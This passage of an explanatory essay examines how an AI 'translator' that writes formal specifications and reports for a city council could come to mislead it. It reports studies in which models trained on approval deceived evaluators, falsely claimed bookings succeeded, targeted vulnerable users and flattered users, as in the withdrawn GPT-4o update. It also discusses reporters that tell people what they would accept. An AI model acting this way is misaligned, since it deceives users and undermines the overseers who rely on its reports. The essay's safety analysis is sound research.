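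*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes an AI built on this principle. Its "Scientist AI" would develop theories about the world and give probabilities for answers to questions, without persistent goals or actions beyond answering. The paper argues that removing one pillar of agency is enough to remove agency, and its design restricts two as a precaution. It also considers how agency might return, through deliberate changes or by accident.

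This argument is convincing for the first arrangement, where the translator writes one specification and stops, but weaker for the second. A system can gain persistent goals and the means to act through the connections between its components, as with the actor and critic, even if developers have removed them from each component separately. Developers would therefore have to apply Kenton's test to the complete system, including the process that produced it.

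People can also give up their control over the system. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* describes "bounded services", which plan, forecast or check work while people keep the authority to act. It identifies their main weakness as their influence on human decisions. A system that cannot act can still shape what people believe, which options they consider and what they treat as urgent, and people who rely on it may stop exercising real control. If the council approves every network it receives, the council's goal no longer guides the system, and the translator's specification determines the city's transport policy.

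Competition may gradually turn the first arrangement into the third. Even if a translator and solver have fixed weights, cities that keep whichever pair pleases their councils could end up with one fitted to the councils' tastes. *The Cartesian Cut in Agentic AI* predicts that end-to-end training will keep replacing separate control software unless developers deliberately resist it, because the resulting systems work better on their own.

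## When does training give the translator a reason to manipulate people?

Developers usually train a translator by scoring its outputs and adjusting it to make high-scoring outputs more likely. If misleading reports score higher than honest ones, training will favor them, even if nobody intended this and the translator rarely misled anyone at the start. In this sense, training can give a translator a reason to manipulate people whether or not it has anything like a motive. Whether misleading reports score higher depends on where the score comes from. Developers might ask council members whether they liked a report, count how often the city uses the system again, or wait to see how well the buses run.

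### How to find a control incentive

Kenton's test can show whether a finished system adapts its messages to their effect on people. In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check before training whether an objective could reward such adaptation. They draw a diagram of the system's decision, its reward and the variables between them, with an arrow wherever one directly affects another. The system has an *instrumental control incentive* over a variable if its reward depends on how its decision changes that variable, apart from anything else the decision changes.

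Write *U* for the reward and *X* for a variable such as the council's beliefs. The definition compares two expected values:

E[*U* after the best decision]

E[*U* after the best decision, but with *X* as it would be after some other decision]

If the two differ for every best way of choosing, the system has a control incentive over *X*. Suppose the highest-scoring report leaves out the shuttle, and 85% of councils approve the plan after reading it. Now imagine that councils read the same report but formed the beliefs a full report would have given them, and only 70% approved. The 15-percentage-point difference comes entirely from the councils' beliefs, so the translator has a control incentive over those beliefs.

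Developers don't need such numbers to spot the danger. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive over a variable exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision to the variable and on to the reward. Their example is a content recommender like the one described earlier, whose posts affect users' opinions and, through them, the clicks that it earns reward for. A translator that earns reward for approval has a similar path:

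report → what the council believes → approval → reward

A path shows only that an incentive is possible. It does not show whether the system gains from true beliefs or false ones. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot compare the strength of incentives and requires people to know what affects what. If the diagram is correct, the absence of a path rules out the incentive, but the system might still change people's beliefs as a side effect of something else it gains from.

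### Five objectives for a translator

Everitt and colleagues did not write about translators, but their method applies to the objectives that developers might choose for one.

| What developers reward | Path from the translator's text to the reward | Does it pass through people's beliefs? |
|---|---|---|
| User approval | Report → beliefs → approval | Yes |
| Continued use | Report → beliefs and mood → return visits | Yes |
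| Success of the finished task | Report → beliefs → decision → measured result | Yes, if people decide whether to adopt the plan |
| Agreement with a back-translation | Text → second model's translation → comparison | No, if software makes the comparison |
| Tested understanding | Report → beliefs → answers to questions | Yes, by design |

*User approval* is easy to collect, but training on it rewards the translator for producing whatever beliefs lead people to approve. Approval can also mislead when nobody is manipulating anyone. *Learning through Discernment* (2026) describes a small language model that shopped for simulated customers and learned from their reactions. Some customers thanked it warmly for trying and left without what they wanted. In three of five runs, the software that interpreted these reactions mistook one to three polite farewells for successes on the first night. Almost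 everything the model learned in those runs came from failed attempts, and its exam scores dropped to between 0 and 3. The other two runs reached 55 and 57, close to the 62 it averaged when learning from the true outcomes. A council that thanks the translator out of courtesy could send it the same false signal.

*Continued use* as a training signal also depends on users' mood and habits. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes how a company improved a chatbot already in public use, reports that predictions of whether users would continue a conversation or click "thumbs up" agreed closely with the team's main measure of quality. But the team judged both signals unsuitable as direct training targets. Users tended to give a thumbs up at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common, so training on it would have encouraged flattery. They also often skipped the thumbs up when the chatbot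 asked a clarifying question and gave it for the final answer. This second bias would be especially bad for a translator, which ought to ask the council what "strand" means before writing a specification.

People may also return to a system because it flatters them. *Sycophancy* is the tendency of an AI to tell people what they want to hear, such as by agreeing with them when they are wrong. The Korean article *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment with 2,405 people that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in *Science* in March 2026. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, participants were more convinced that they were right in a personal conflict and less willing to apologize. They also trusted the AI more and were more eager to use it again. So a developer who rewarded return visits would have rewarded the sycophancy.

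A reward for *success of the finished task* still depends on what the council believes, because the council has to adopt the network before anyone can measure the queues. It seems safer, though, because flattery alone can't shorten a bus queue. If developers measure only average waits, the translator gains by hiding the shuttle, because the network with the shuttle scores well on waits but the council might reject it if it knew about the shuttle. If they also count how many residents reach the hospital, hiding the shuttle would lower the score. A translator rewarded for results gains by misleading people only where the measure of success differs from what those people would want.

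In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) compared this objective with approval by training chatbots to advise shoppers who could not see the products' features. When training used ratings given at the end of the conversation, simulated shoppers gave higher ratings but benefited less. One chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K screens when neither did. In the alternative method, the rating came after another language model had simulated what would happen following the purchase. Liang and colleagues argue that the chatbot could not skew the simulation's errors in its favor, because the simulated outcomes do not depend on what it told the shopper.

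They then tested the two kinds of chatbot on 200 people, who rated the conversation before and after learning whether the product they had chosen met their requirements. The first ratings were similar, averaging 3.74 out of 5 for the approval-trained chatbot and 3.69 for the other. After people learned the outcome, the averages were 2.65 and 3.71. Of those who used the approval-trained chatbot, 64% regretted their decision, compared with 23% for the other. Under both methods, the chatbot's reward still depended on what shoppers believed, but the second method usually penalized false beliefs. Shoppers learn quickly whether a television has the right screen, but a city might take years to discover what a bus network has done to an outlying district. Simulating those years would itself require a good model of how people use buses.

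*Agreement with a back-translation* could remove people from the path between the translator's output and its reward. A second model would turn the specification back into ordinary language, and software would reward the translator for how closely the result matched the original request. The translator would then have no control incentive over the council's beliefs, at least for a single request. If the council could revise its request after talking to the translator, the translator might gain by steering it toward requests that are easy to translate.

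This objective removes a reason to mislead, but it does not prevent mistakes. A rule of two buses an hour at every stop might be translated back as "outlying districts keep a regular service". That matches the request well enough, but the rule still permits the shuttle. Back-translation may work better for reports. If the second model had to reconstruct the network from the translator's report, the translator would lose reward for omitting that the shuttle never leaves its district. But the report that lets a model reconstruct the network most accurately might be a list of routes too long for any council member to finish.

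With *tested understanding*, council members read the report and then answer questions about the plan, such as whether someone in an outlying district can reach the hospital by bus. The translator still has a control incentive over their beliefs, but it gets more reward when those beliefs match the answer key. A good teacher has much the same incentive. But if nobody asks about the hospital, the translator gains nothing by mentioning it, and if the translator writes the key, a council that believes a false report will score full marks. The translator would find it much harder to exploit questions that someone else writes from the plan itself after the report is finished.

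### Reporting what it knows or what people would accept

In his post about hiding information, Christiano worried that an AI might learn to predict people's answers instead of giving honest ones. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out that problem in detail in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and chooses a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, but their videos still look fine. To predict these videos correctly, the AI must in some way represent the tampering. Christiano and colleagues want to train a *reporter*, an added component that answers questions about what the AI knows.

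*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes two ways a reporter could answer. The *direct translator* converts the AI's picture of the situation into human concepts and answers from that. For example, if the AI represents what is at every point in space, the reporter looks up where the diamond is and says whether that place is inside the vault. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video and gives that answer. If the diamond is gone but the camera still shows it, the direct translator says it is gone and the human simulator says it is safe.

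Suppose the council asks whether people in the outlying districts can still get where they need to go. An honest translator would check the routes and answer no. A translator that worked like the human simulator would answer yes, because that is what it predicts the council would conclude from a table of bus frequencies.

Ordinary feedback may not distinguish an honest reporter from a human simulator. Developers can train a reporter only on questions that people can answer reliably, such as questions about small networks whose routes they can trace by hand. On these questions, both give the same answers and earn the same score. If people make mistakes, the human simulator does better. Suppose city staff label 1,000 training questions and get 20 wrong. The honest reporter matches 980 labels, while a perfect human simulator matches all 1,000. More careful labeling would shrink this advantage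 but not reverse it.

Christiano and colleagues find it plausible that a reporter would learn to translate directly, since the AI has already worked out what is going on. They do not predict that training will produce the human simulator, but they want a method that works even in the worst case, so they look for any realistic situation in which a proposal would fail. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more. A dishonest reporter could defeat it by using the AI's internal state as a source of random numbers to pick which situation to describe from those that fit the video. Its answers would then vary without becoming more honest.

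The reporter can learn to tell people what they would accept, even though it has no control incentive over their beliefs. City staff write the labels before it answers, so its answers cannot affect what they believe. The diagrams of Everitt and colleagues therefore do not show this problem. An objective with no path through people's beliefs does not guarantee honest reports.

A human simulator leaves people's mistakes uncorrected but doesn't try to change anyone's mind. It becomes more dangerous when a solver searches for plans that receive good reports. The simulator would give a good report to any network whose faults the council could not see, so the solver would be rewarded for finding such networks. The solver could therefore end up choosing plans that fool people without modeling people at all.

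### How a small advantage in approval grows

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. Developers usually teach a second model to predict the ratings and use its predictions as the reward. They also add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, so that training does not ruin its other abilities. A number β sets the strength of this penalty. In the ideal case, training changes the probability of each message as follows:

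new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

Suppose the translator has two possible reports on the bus network. The true one mentions the shuttle's fault, starts with a probability of 90% and earns an approval of 0.70. The misleading one leaves the fault out, starts at 10% and earns 0.85. With β = 0.05, the weights are:

true: 0.90 × exp(0.70 / 0.05) = 0.90 × e¹⁴ ≈ 1.08 million

misleading: 0.10 × exp(0.85 / 0.05) = 0.10 × e¹⁷ ≈ 2.42 million

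The new probability of the misleading report is 2.42 / (1.08 + 2.42), or about 69%. The share of true reports falls from 90% to 31%, but average approval rises from 71.5% to about 80%, so a developer who watched only approval would think the translator had improved.

The final probability of the misleading report depends heavily on the penalty, reaching only 33% with β = 0.1 but more than 99% with β = 0.02. It also depends on the starting probability. With β = 0.05, a misleading report that started at 1% instead of 10% would reach 17%, and one that started at zero would stay there. This kind of training amplifies what a model already does, so a translator that almost never misleads at the start is much safer.

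Even imperfect checking can reverse this result. Suppose councils discovered a quarter of the misleading reports before rating them and gave those reports no approval. The average approval of a misleading report would fall to about 0.64, and the probability of a misleading report would drop from 10% to about 3%. With these numbers, councils need to catch only about 18% of misleading reports to remove the translator's advantage from misleading them. Approval training is therefore dangerous mainly when people rarely discover misleading reports before rating them.

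### Experiments with approval training

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how approval training affects real people's judgment. In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked and could run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and the evaluators did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

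The team did not instruct the models to mislead anyone. For the questions, it tried two reward models trained on human judgments, one specific to the task and one based on people's general preferences between chatbots. For programming, it rewarded code that passed the two simplest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests.

| Training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before | Wrong outputs accepted after |
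|---|---|---|---|
| Judgments of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| General preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Two simple program tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly made the outputs more correct. In the earlier audit calculation, the danger came from a rise in the share of bad designs that look good, and the last two columns measure a similar rise. After training, the models invented more convincing evidence and defended wrong answers more consistently. Their faulty programs were harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote.

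Wen and colleagues also trained models by rewarding correct outputs. These models became more accurate, and the evaluators' acceptance of wrong outputs rose much less. But on the reading task the models' explanations were generally unconvincing, and the evaluators often chose "not sure". This is a drawback for a translator, which has to explain things. Rewarding correct results may remove a reason to mislead without teaching a model to explain well.

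The models had about seven billion parameters, and the evaluators worked under short time limits. A council that studies a plan for months should catch more mistakes than someone with three minutes. But the plan would be far more complicated than a reading question, and the translator would be more capable than these models.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) used simulated users who gave a thumbs up or thumbs down. In one setting, a chatbot tried to book a ticket, but the booking tool failed. Users could not see the failure and tended to respond badly when the chatbot told them about it. Over repeated training, the chatbot learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to question whether the user should travel at all. A council that cannot inspect the solver's output depends in much the same way on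 its translator to report that output accurately.

The chatbot also learned to treat users differently. The team set up a therapy-like setting in which only 2% of users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging harmful behavior, such as drug abuse. The chatbot learned to recognize these users from background information and encouraged their harmful behavior, while giving most other users appropriate advice. A translator that served hundreds of cities could similarly learn which few councils never check its reports. Developers who sampled the reports at random might see nothing wrong.

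Two attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training did little, even when it made up 75% of the data. In the other attempt, a second language model removed harmful conversations from the training data. The chatbot stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage users from booking instead, which the second model was less likely to flag.

Some of the effects were weak. The trained models often scored about the same as before on standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language, and the model that targeted 2% of users showed no difference. Williams and colleagues had expected the tests to detect the harm, because the behavior did spread among their own settings. They think the tests probably missed it because they lacked the kinds of input that trigger it, but the harm may instead have stayed within the settings used for training. Training over conversations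 of up to ten steps also did not make the models significantly more harmful than training over one or two. The team attributes this to unstable training and expects larger effects with better methods.

The experiment's main weakness is that it relies on simulation. The researchers decided which users would reward harmful behavior, and they describe one of their settings as unrealistic. Their results show that a model can find and exploit such users if they exist, but not how common such users are.

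### The withdrawn update to GPT-4o

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Around 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

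The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Before the release, some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no specific test for sycophancy. The other tests looked good, and OpenAI released the model because the small group of users who tried it liked it. The company later called this the wrong decision.

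We would expect this sort of mistake from the calculation, since approval improved while the behavior became worse. But the case doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, because the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data. OpenAI also described its explanation as an early assessment. The case also shows that people can notice obvious sycophancy quickly. OpenAI recognized the problem within days of the release, with the help of early user feedback, but a report that leaves out a shuttle would attract far less attention.

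### How much sycophancy comes from feedback?

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem feedback causes. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) used the same formula as the bus calculation to show that training makes a model more sycophantic when answers that agree with a user's mistake are overrepresented among high-reward answers. To find out how often this happens, they added a wrong suggestion from the user to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of the questions.

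They then had a model generate several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest reward. Choosing from more answers made the model more sycophantic on questions where the reward favored agreement, and more truthful on the others. The same training signal can therefore make a translator more honest on some subjects and less honest on others, and an average over all subjects may hide both changes.

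*Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) concludes that preference training may contribute to sycophancy but plays only a secondary role, contrary to the common assumption that it is the main cause. The paper measures sycophancy at each stage of training in three families of openly documented models, OLMo, Tülu and SmolLM3. The stages include pretraining, *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model imitates selected responses to instructions, and then training on preferences between pairs of responses.

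Other work also finds sycophancy before any training on human feedback. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites a study of OLMo 2 in which a user's suggested answer began to influence the model within the first few billion tokens of pretraining. It also describes research that found internal patterns linked to sycophancy during pretraining and used them to steer models after later training. This is unsurprising if human writing contains many examples of people agreeing out of politeness.

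The evidence on later training is mixed. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarizes one study in which larger size and instruction training increased sycophancy. In another study, of 17 models, alignment training increased sycophancy, while larger size and reasoning training made models more resistant to it. The paper also describes an analysis of Anthropic's preference data in which matching a user's views was among the best predictors of which response people preferred.

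These findings can be reconciled because, in the formula, feedback multiplies a probability that earlier training has already set. If pretraining and fine-tuning produce most of a model's sycophancy, preference training may add little on average and still greatly increase it wherever people reward agreement. Avoiding approval as a training objective would therefore remove one source of pressure on a translator but would not make it honest, because a translator built from an ordinary language model starts with that model's tendency to agree with people.

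The results of *Don't Blame The Preferences* also may not carry over to a translator that keeps learning from its own users. The developers of those models produced most of the preference data with other language models rather than user ratings. Williams and colleagues point out that even when paid annotators do the rating, a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only exploit weaknesses that most annotators share. But a translator can identify the council it is writing for. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that feedback rewards agreement more strongly when the person who asks a question rates the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief tend to prefer answers that agree with it. They did not test this, but a council that rates reports on its own request would be in that position.

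## How far can a translator mislead people, and can they catch it?

The harm a misleading translator could do depends on how readily people believe it and how often they notice something is wrong. Researchers have measured both, though mostly in settings unlike a council reading a report about buses.

### How much a conversation can change people's minds

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations. In the main experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI or a person for a median of 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group discussed a non-political topic. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, spent about eight paid hours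 on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points further. Among people who began by opposing a policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% across the groups who talked to human persuaders. In a separate experiment, people could donate part of a £1 bonus. Professional fundraisers raised the average donation by about 7 pence, and an AI raised it by 21 pence.

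Much of the AI systems' advantage seems to come from volume. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the team held an AI to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. The number of claims predicted the effect on opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also poor at noticing errors, since the share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied or made things up.

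The effect fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. In an earlier experiment, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), between 36% and 42% of the effect remained after a month. But a council might vote a week after reading the translator's report, when more of the effect may remain. The same paper found that AI was 41–52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single written message, so a translator that answers the council's questions probably has more influence than one that only sends a document.

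*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) found a much smaller effect in everyday use. The researchers randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single, openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the open conversation shifted them by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

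The chatbot could argue only when users happened to raise the subject, so this doesn't show that covert persuasion is weak whenever it occurs. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, since a chatbot can't force people into a persuasive conversation. Tadepalli (2026) similarly argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the strong effects found in studies haven't appeared outside them, even though every political campaign has access to the technology.

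A translator doesn't have this problem of reach, because the council always asks it about the bus network and members have to read the answer to do their job. Their exposure is similar to that of people in the open conversation, even if the translator hides its aim as the covert chatbot did.

### When people want an explanation

Policy debates also differ from a translator's work because someone arguing about immigration usually has an opinion to defend, whereas the council has never seen the new network and wants help understanding it. Two experiments on advice are closer to the council's situation.

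In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) asked people to choose between two virtual index funds, one of which was strictly better. A chatbot that promoted the better fund raised the share of people who chose it by more than 20 percentage points. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund lowered that share by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers, whom the team paid to persuade, had significantly less effect.

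In Salvi, Cuevas and Ribeiro's *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book using either a search engine or a language model. They didn't know that the researchers had randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored and were promoting them. Salvi and colleagues report that persuasion by the language model nearly tripled the effect of the promotion. The shoppers wanted a good book and had the language model to help them find one, much as the council wants a good network and relies on the translator to describe it. But choosing a book is a small decision, and a council has staff, opponents and journalists who may also look at the plan.

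An AI can change minds a great deal without trying to persuade anyone. *Just the Facts* (2026) studied conversations about conspiracy theories. An AI that provided relevant facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief by 11.6 points. This was not detectably different from the effect of a version that was trying to persuade. Only a version that had to argue without evidence did clearly worse. An honest translator could therefore change the council's opinion as much as a manipulative one, so developers can't identify manipulation by measuring how far opinion moves.

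False explanations can persuade people about as well as true ones. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a language model that argued for or against it. The models could substantially raise or lower belief, and people rated the one arguing for the conspiracy as more informative and more collaborative. But a later correction reversed the increase in belief, and telling the model to provide only accurate information made it much worse at promoting conspiracies. That instruction would help less with a report like the one that leaves out the shuttle, because every statement in it is accurate.

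People also tend to argue less with an AI. In experiments described in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), a language model wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to another person. Those who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded. Many people in the pilot studies said that an AI's position was fixed, so they presumably saw little point in arguing with it. A council that thinks this way might never mention a doubt about evening buses, even though an objection would lead the translator to revise the specification.

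The evidence on warnings is mixed. The chatbot in Greubel and colleagues' experiment had just as much influence when the team presented it as a bank's chatbot and disclosed the bank's interest. Telling people the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect in *Just the Facts* either. However, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, found that ChatGPT was less able to correct people's economic misconceptions when they had heard it was politically biased. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) reports some protection from a general warning before the conversation. The AI in DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment was correcting mistakes, so their result also suggests that a council that distrusts its translator may be harder to inform as well as harder to mislead.

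### Can people tell when a specification is wrong?

A translator can fail the council by writing a specification that doesn't match what the council meant or by misdescribing the result. If people could read specifications reliably, they would catch the first kind of error before the solver began its search.

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this with signal temporal logic (STL), a formal language for rules about how things change over time. Sixty-two people looked at a simple game of capture the flag on a grid and a specification for the blue team's movements. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win the game for blue, whether some plans could meet it and still lose, or whether no plan could meet it. The participants included people from formal methods research groups and members of the public.

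Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Participants tended to answer "valid", and they were wrong more often than right when a specification allowed blue to lose. Siu and colleagues suspect that many looked for one winning plan and stopped there. A council member who checks the bus rule by imagining a sensible network would make the same mistake, because a sensible network also satisfies the rule that permits the shuttle.

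Translating the symbols into English did not significantly improve accuracy, though participants preferred the English. Those who knew formal methods did better, but they were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. The game was new to all participants, so people who work with one system for years might do better. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed such specifications were interpretable, and none had tested the claim on anyone other than the authors.

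In a more recent experiment, Kaufman and Murali (2026, *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*) studied AI-written specifications with AI-written explanations. They showed 86 Python programmers short functions and asked whether an assertion, a line of code stating what must be true of the result, was correct. The programmers were right about 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases.

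The earlier calculation about audits shows how little their approval is worth. If half of the assertions are correct, the chance that an approved one is correct is:

0.74 / (0.74 + 0.51) ≈ 59%

If only a third of specifications are correct, approval raises the chance that a given one is correct to 42%. A one-third rate may be realistic for hard cases. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) tested recent models on tasks that included a faulty program, and only about a third to a half of their well-formed specifications were correct. A newer model, GPT-5.5, wrote many more well-formed specifications than the others, but only about a third of them were correct.

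Plain-language explanations gave the programmers no overall benefit. Poor explanations led to less accurate judgments than good ones did, and made programmers more confident than they were with no explanation. Kaufman and Murali took their assertions and comments from older models, and a current model would probably write fewer bad comments. But a translator could write bad ones on purpose to mislead its readers, and the result suggests that those readers would feel more certain.

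Kaufman and Murali's results support davidad's distrust of an AI's account of the formal text, but they also raise a problem for his plan to have people understand the text itself, because the programmers did poorly even when they had it in front of them. People seem to need something easier to judge than either the formal text or an AI's account of it.

AI help looks better when people can test their work. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), seven master's students completed 18 of 21 verification tasks with an AI tool. But each task came with tests that would pass only if the specification was correct, and nobody can give the council such tests for its own request.

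### The district that loses its evening buses

Suppose the council has added a rule about reaching the hospital, so the shuttle is no longer a problem. The translator still has to define "two buses an hour". Buses in the city run for 18 hours a day, from six in the morning until midnight. The council meant two buses in every hour, but the translator defines *f*ᵢ as the number of buses that call at a stop in a day divided by 18, and keeps the condition *f*ᵢ ≥ 2.

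| Timetable at an outlying stop | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. | 6 p.m. to midnight | Daily average | Two in every hour? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread evenly | 24 buses | 12 buses | 2 an hour | Yes |
| Ends at six | 36 buses | None | 2 an hour | No |

Both timetables satisfy the formula. The district keeps its stop in both, but in the second, service ends too early for anyone who works late to get home. If ending early saves anything the specification counts, the solver is likely to find the second timetable. A commenter on davidad's plan made this point about proofs in general, writing that whatever searches for a policy is "putting adversarial pressure on your theorem".

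*Translating back* is the easiest check to run. A second model reads the formula and writes "every stop has at least two buses an hour", which is almost exactly what the council asked for. The mistake goes undetected because the English phrase covers both meanings. A careful model might add "on average over the day", but a busy reader could easily miss those words.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) measured how often this happens. Back-translation accepted at least one specification for 65% of tasks in one set of results and 52% in the other. Both figures were well above the share of tasks that had any correct candidate specification, so the check must have accepted wrong ones for many tasks. The paper's stricter method accepted a specification for only 30% and 9% of tasks. A city using a check that strict would often have no specification to give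 the solver.

*A second translator*, working separately from the first, might notice the mistake. Suppose each translator misreads 20% of requests. If their errors were independent, both would misread the same request only 4% of the time. But if half of each translator's errors come from wording that misleads both, this rises to about 11%. For example, two language models that learned from similar planning documents might both treat a bus frequency as a daily average. In the same paper, choosing the most common answer among several translations accepted wrong specifications for many tasks, as back-translation did.

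A second translator is more useful when it disagrees with the first. If one writes a daily average and the other writes a minimum for each hour, the council learns that its request was ambiguous. Developers can also look for disagreement by rewording the request and translating it again. In *Toward a Science of Intent*, Armesto and Kolb (2026) propose a similar conceptual measure for AI agents, which treats permission to act as unstable if it changes when someone paraphrases the instructions. They have not tested it.

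Once there are two readings, software can search for a concrete case on which they differ, as Dalrymple and colleagues suggested. In this example, it would find the timetable that ends at six. If ordinary solving software does the search, the translator no longer chooses which cases the council sees.

Several sources support this approach. Siu and colleagues recommend showing people example plans beside a specification and asking them which of several specifications is right, instead of whether a single one is. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes a tool that draws an example satisfying whatever formula the user has written. Its developers found it useful even though they were trained in logic. Cases can also save time. If there are eight possible readings and each case rules out half of those left, three cases are enough to find the right one. *Intent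 Formalization* (2026) argues that each such question the user has to answer should yield as many correct specifications as possible.

Cases still miss any requirement that none of the candidate readings include. If neither translator's formula covers wheelchair access, comparing the formulas won't produce a case with a stop that wheelchair users can't reach. Automated tests have a similar limit. *Spec-Harness* (2026) scores a specification by whether it accepts correct examples and rejects deliberately altered ones, and its main score matched human reviewers' judgment on 67 of 100 specifications.

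*Expert review* catches errors that proofs cannot. *AuXSpec* (2026) reports 14 errors that its team found in the reference specifications while preparing a benchmark of 300 problems. Human review found nine that no other check caught. In all nine cases the team had already proved a theorem about the specification, but it was about the wrong statement. The reviewer, one of the paper's authors, had experience with the proof language and compared each part with the written description.

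Experts make mistakes too. *Intent Formalization* reports that automated measures found five faulty specifications that human labelers had missed, all caused by copying and pasting. An expert in formal logic may also not know how people in an outlying district live. The expert can tell the council that the formula averages over the day, but someone who takes the nine o'clock bus home is more likely to say why that matters. Similarly, *Intent Formalization* says that in software the user is the only authority on whether a specification is correct.

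For the evening buses, it would probably be best to start with two translators producing rival readings. Software can then find a timetable that one reading allows and the other rules out, so that residents as well as the council can review it. Finally, an expert can confirm that the final formula excludes the bad timetable. This would take longer than reading a summary, but much less time than everyone learning the notation.

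### Checking the report

A translator could write the right formula and still misdescribe the result. Software can recompute any number in the report from the timetable, so a false average would be easy to catch. An omission is harder to catch, such as reporting "two buses an hour" without mentioning the evening.

One way to catch a misleading report is to ask the same question of the report and of the plan. A model that has read only the report would answer that a resident can catch a bus home at nine, but a search of the timetable would find no such bus. *Fidelity Probes for Specification–Code Alignment* (2026) uses questions like this to compare written specifications with programs. An expert confirmed 119 of 120 reference answers. An AI judged whether the specification agreed with those answers, and only 93 of its 120 verdicts were right at first, rising to 109 after the specification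 was revised. Five of 30 corrections made by AI introduced new errors.

The bus question is easier than most, because software can answer it from the timetable without an AI judge. But someone has to think to ask about buses at nine in the evening, as with the tests of understanding described earlier. Residents could supply such questions, and the city could keep some secret until the report is finished.

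The translator might also pass every question by telling the council about the evening gap in the ninth paragraph of a long report. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell what matters most. Limiting the report's length would make it harder for the translator to persuade through volume, but would also give it a reason to leave things out. A better rule might be to start every report with the groups that lose the most under the plan.

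### Reading what the translator leaves unsaid

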